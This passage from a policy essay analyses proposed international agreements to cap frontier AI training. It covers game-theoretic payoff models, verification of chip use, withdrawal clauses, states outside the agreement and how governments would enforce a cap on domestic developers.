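Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement mainly has to create trust between states. People who favour a race already believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about their own survival. If both are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it succeeds. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even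 a controllable superintelligence would give a few people enough power to overthrow a democracy.

They illustrate the choice with simple payoffs. If two states both hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is the better choice when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

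or when *p* is above one-ninth, about 11%. On these numbers, even patchy inspection would be enough, and Katzke and Futerman expect little need for punishment.

They also describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would reverse that decision, even without sanctions, if inspections convinced the United States that the chance of China building superintelligence had fallen below 10%.

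The argument is persuasive for a government that shares its premises, but Trump appears to share only one of them. He said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", but he also called the technology "almost completely good". He might come to see more danger, and he did also say that AI "may be too super". Until he does, he would want to race even if a treaty's inspectors gave him reason to trust that China was holding back, because he seems to expect a large prize and little danger.

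### The advantage of cheating first

Their result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for a state that races alone. The table below raises only that payoff and keeps their other numbers. It assumes that if the other state discovers the cheating in time, it races too, and the cheating state gets a payoff of 1.

| Payoff from racing alone | Minimum chance that the rival holds back, without inspection | Chance of timely discovery needed to deter cheating |
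|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | None |
| 6 | 20% | None |
| 9 | 50% | None |
| 15 | No chance is high enough | 36% |
| 50 | No chance is high enough | 82% |
| 100 | No chance is high enough | 91% |

The benefit of mutual restraint is the same in every row, so the treaty's stability depends on how much a state gains by breaking it first. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the trust problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the treaty needs inspectors who can discover violations early. If it is worth more than 19, the inspectors have to discover more than half of the violations in time.

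The assumption of a decisive military advantage partly weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument, because it makes a race more dangerous but also makes a successful secret project more valuable. They can set the payoff for racing alone at 2 only because they expect a lone racer to face attack, loss of control or political upheaval at home. A government confident in its engineers might set it much higher.

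### What would states accept?

Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US energy official, is much more pessimistic. In *Regulating AI Development*, he says he thinks three features of AI rule out a comprehensive treaty.

The first is verification. Inspectors can find the enrichment plants and rare materials that nuclear programmes need, but a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. The second is self-interest. He argues that states keep agreements while they require little sacrifice, and that AI brings military power as well as wealth, so the temptation to cheat would grow as the technology improved. Open societies would comply visibly, while authoritarian ones could in practice choose whether to comply. The third is that AI has many good uses. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all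 press a government to lift limits on AI, whereas few voters mind if their country never builds a nuclear weapon.

Koonin instead wants governments to require transparency at home, defend against misuse, keep American developers in the lead and seek narrow agreements. He suggests that these agreements cover weapons without meaningful human control, AI design of biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He models them on the effort to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening works because few people have a legitimate need for those sequences, and orders have to pass through a supplier.

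His warning about self-interest fits much of what happened under earlier treaties, although tanker owners did obey an expensive rule once port authorities could see violations and detain ships. His claim that AI has no physical chokepoint is less convincing. The largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the US government already considers these chips important enough to restrict which ones China may buy.

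His narrow agreements ask states to give up less, so they are easier to sign, but they may be harder to verify than a limit on large training runs. The understanding reached in Shenzhen resembles the first item on his list, but an outside observer can't tell whether a human approved a drone's target. A state can also design a weapon with a fairly small model in an ordinary laboratory.

### A treaty against superintelligence

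The most detailed proposal for a deep agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition under these rules:

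- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on methods that bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement impossible to verify.

People could keep using existing models. The limits might last for decades, until scientists had a long record of solving the problem of controlling such systems.

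This would add much more restraint. The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks, including giving up America's lead, forgoing useful new models and risking leaks of sensitive information to inspectors. They also accept that the political will does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency and building up to the full agreement.

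Governments would probably resist the research ban more than any other part of the agreement, and Scher and colleagues dislike it themselves. They include it because better methods have historically cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level. Without the ban, developers could build steadily more capable models under a fixed ceiling on computation, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, approaching the size of home computers. To enforce the ban, governments would have to interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use spies. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes enforcement more feasible.

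### What inspectors would have to see

Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would need to know where the chips are, whether they are training a new model or running an old one, and how many operations each training run uses. Counting only new chips would miss the existing ones. If states declared their chips voluntarily, each would suspect the others of hiding some.

Inspection can add restraint if it makes cheating many times slower or more expensive, even if cheating remains possible. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might use half of that. At this rate, the 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. To finish in three months, a cheater would need about 260 chips, costing about $8 million, and would have to hide them together or spread them over 16 or more sites.

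A state could probably hide a run that small. Hiding a run of 10²⁷ operations would be much harder, because it would take about 260,000 of the same chips and hundreds of megawatts of power. Koonin's doubts are therefore strongest for low limits. His example, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers, is roughly the size at which the limit of 10²⁴ operations would start to apply. Katzke and Futerman are referring to much larger projects when they describe secrecy as very difficult.

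Inspectors might also learn things that help a rival plan an attack, the problem that has made arms control rare. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the machines that train frontier models away from those that run military systems, so that inspectors can visit the training machines without seeing the military ones. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that report what kind of work the chips are doing. Until engineers have built these mechanisms, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips.

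### How easily could a state leave?

Arms treaties usually let a member withdraw after giving notice. The first START treaty required six months' notice, its successor New START required three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considered what notice period would suit an AI treaty, assuming that the NATO countries and China had agreed to cap training runs.

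He recommends a four-month notice period for leaving the agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre, and he thinks members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a longer notice period could hold members back until that country had caught up. Four months is fairly short by past standards, since only 28% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements were shorter.

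A notice period removes much of the advantage of leaving first, because rivals can prepare at the same time. But it also means that parties can rely on each other only for the length of the notice. If that is four months, a developer deciding whether to cancel a data centre that would open in two years can't tell from the treaty whether its rivals will still be bound by then. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so the United States could probably respond to a Chinese withdrawal before losing its lead. China, which is already behind, would not have the same assurance if the United States withdrew.

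Exit clauses can increase or reduce the restraint an agreement adds. A government that may leave if circumstances change can accept a stricter limit than it would accept permanently. But if it leaves as soon as the limit becomes burdensome, the treaty adds restraint only when complying is easier. Finke would allow withdrawal only after "extraordinary events". Several arms treaties include this condition, but it did not stop the United States from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and states still dispute whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid.

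Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI. Members might still be able to leave, because the general law of treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, and he thinks the rise of an outside developer could qualify.

He also proposes that the agreement last five years, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to raise the cap. Members could then accept the organisation's conditions, extend the agreement for two years or end it. With a fixed end date, developers that expect the cap to disappear could stockpile chips and prepare larger runs, so the agreement would only postpone some of those runs.

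### A training cap at three levels

The effect of a cap depends heavily on where it is set, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American developer's largest training run uses 10²⁷ operations, its Chinese rival's uses 10²⁶, and one by a developer in a country outside the agreement uses 10²⁵. Without a cap, each developer would triple the size of its largest run every year. Better methods also triple what developers get from each operation every year, so "effective training" (operations multiplied by efficiency) would grow ninefold a year.

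| | Cap of 10²⁸, above current use | Cap of 10²⁷, at current use | Cap of 10²⁶, below current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| American leader | No change for 2.1 years | Stops enlarging its runs at once | Cuts new runs by 90% |
| Chinese rival | No change for 4.2 years | No change for 2.1 years | Stops enlarging its runs at once |
| Leader's effective training after 2.1 years (today = 1) | 100, as without a cap | 10 | 1 |
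| Outside developer reaches the cap after | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| What a violator needs | A much larger set of chips | More chips, or more time on its present ones | Only chips it already has |

The highest cap adds no restraint at first, so a researcher who checked after a year would find full compliance. It might add a lot later, because governments can agree to it before it constrains anyone. At first, they would need little more than declarations and satellite images of new data centres to verify compliance. However, the leading state might withdraw in the third year, just as the cap begins to bind.

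A cap at current use roughly halves the pace of the leader's progress, because its methods keep improving but its training runs stop growing. The Chinese rival loses nothing for two years, by which time its runs are as large as the leader's. China would therefore find this cap much easier to accept than a United States determined to stay ahead. The United States might agree if it feared losing control more than losing its lead, or if it got something else in return. The leader could cheat by extending a training run or diverting chips that normally serve customers, so inspectors would have to work inside the largest data centres.

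The lowest cap would slow the leader's Chinese rival too, so it may be a better deal for the leader than it looks. The rival would take two years to match today's best American model, compared with about one year under no cap or a cap at current use. For two years the leader's new models would be worse than those it already has, but it could keep selling the old ones.

This cap is also the hardest to enforce, because a violator could resume large runs on its existing machines within days. Other members would have to notice at once and respond before the run finished. Reputation alone seems too weak for that, though Finke assumes it is most of what would hold great powers to an agreement. He also mentions a stronger method, in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can shut it down. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which might leave a violator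 a decade from success, but chose to keep them so that people could go on using today's AI.

Finke points out that even a cap below current computing use doesn't stop progress. At the assumed rate of improvement, better methods make up for a 90% cut in about two years. If AI systems began to improve the methods tenfold a year, that would take one year. The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a thousandth of the leader's present run in this example. Without a research ban, better methods would make up for that cut in a little over six years at the assumed rate.

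### States that stay outside

A lower cap also lets outsiders catch up sooner. In the example, the outside developer needs more than four years to reach a cap set at current use, but two to reach the lowest cap. The developer already exceeds 10²⁴, so from the start the draft treaty would have to bring in its country or cut off its chips.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused as well, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between just the two countries could therefore be useful, for example by allowing time for safety research, but it could not sustain a ban for decades.

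Coalition members would attract other countries with security guarantees and access to computers for permitted uses, and pressure the rest with sanctions. They would also refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Few companies can produce either, so the coalition would have more control over non-members than most treaties provide. As a last resort, members could disrupt a dangerous project. Doing this to a nuclear-armed state could start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear, so the threat is most credible against states without nuclear weapons, which the coalition has the least need to threaten. Controlling chips is safer, but it becomes less effective as more countries learn to make their own.

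### From a government's promise to a developer's conduct

A treaty binds governments, which then have to restrain the companies. In June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models off the market by sending a letter, but no AI law in force lets it stop a training run. To comply with a treaty cap on training, Trump would need new legislation, an untested use of older powers or the developers' cooperation. The Chinese government can give its companies orders more easily, but outsiders would find it harder to learn whether it had done so. This is why the draft treaty lets the United States and China each verify the other's compliance independently.

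Some developers might welcome a cap. Finke recounts that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in a public conversation in 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Anthropic had also said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did. A treaty with working inspections could meet that condition. Because governments would impose the limit, companies would not risk breaking antitrust law by agreeing on one themselves. For these companies, the treaty would mostly add assurance that their rivals would slow down too. It would also cover companies such as Meta, whose chief executive rejects an industry-wide slowdown.

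Companies could try to avoid an agreement's limits by moving their training abroad. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres outside the country. He wants to keep the investment at home, but the policy would also make it easier to check whether the United States was keeping its promise. The Commerce Department has separately restricted which processors Chinese customers can rent through data centres in other countries, as TechRadar reported.

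Governments may also want to train frontier models themselves. If a treaty limited companies but exempted military laboratories, a state could comply fully while moving the chips and many of the engineers into a secret project. The cap therefore has to apply to every large training run in a member's territory, including the government's own.
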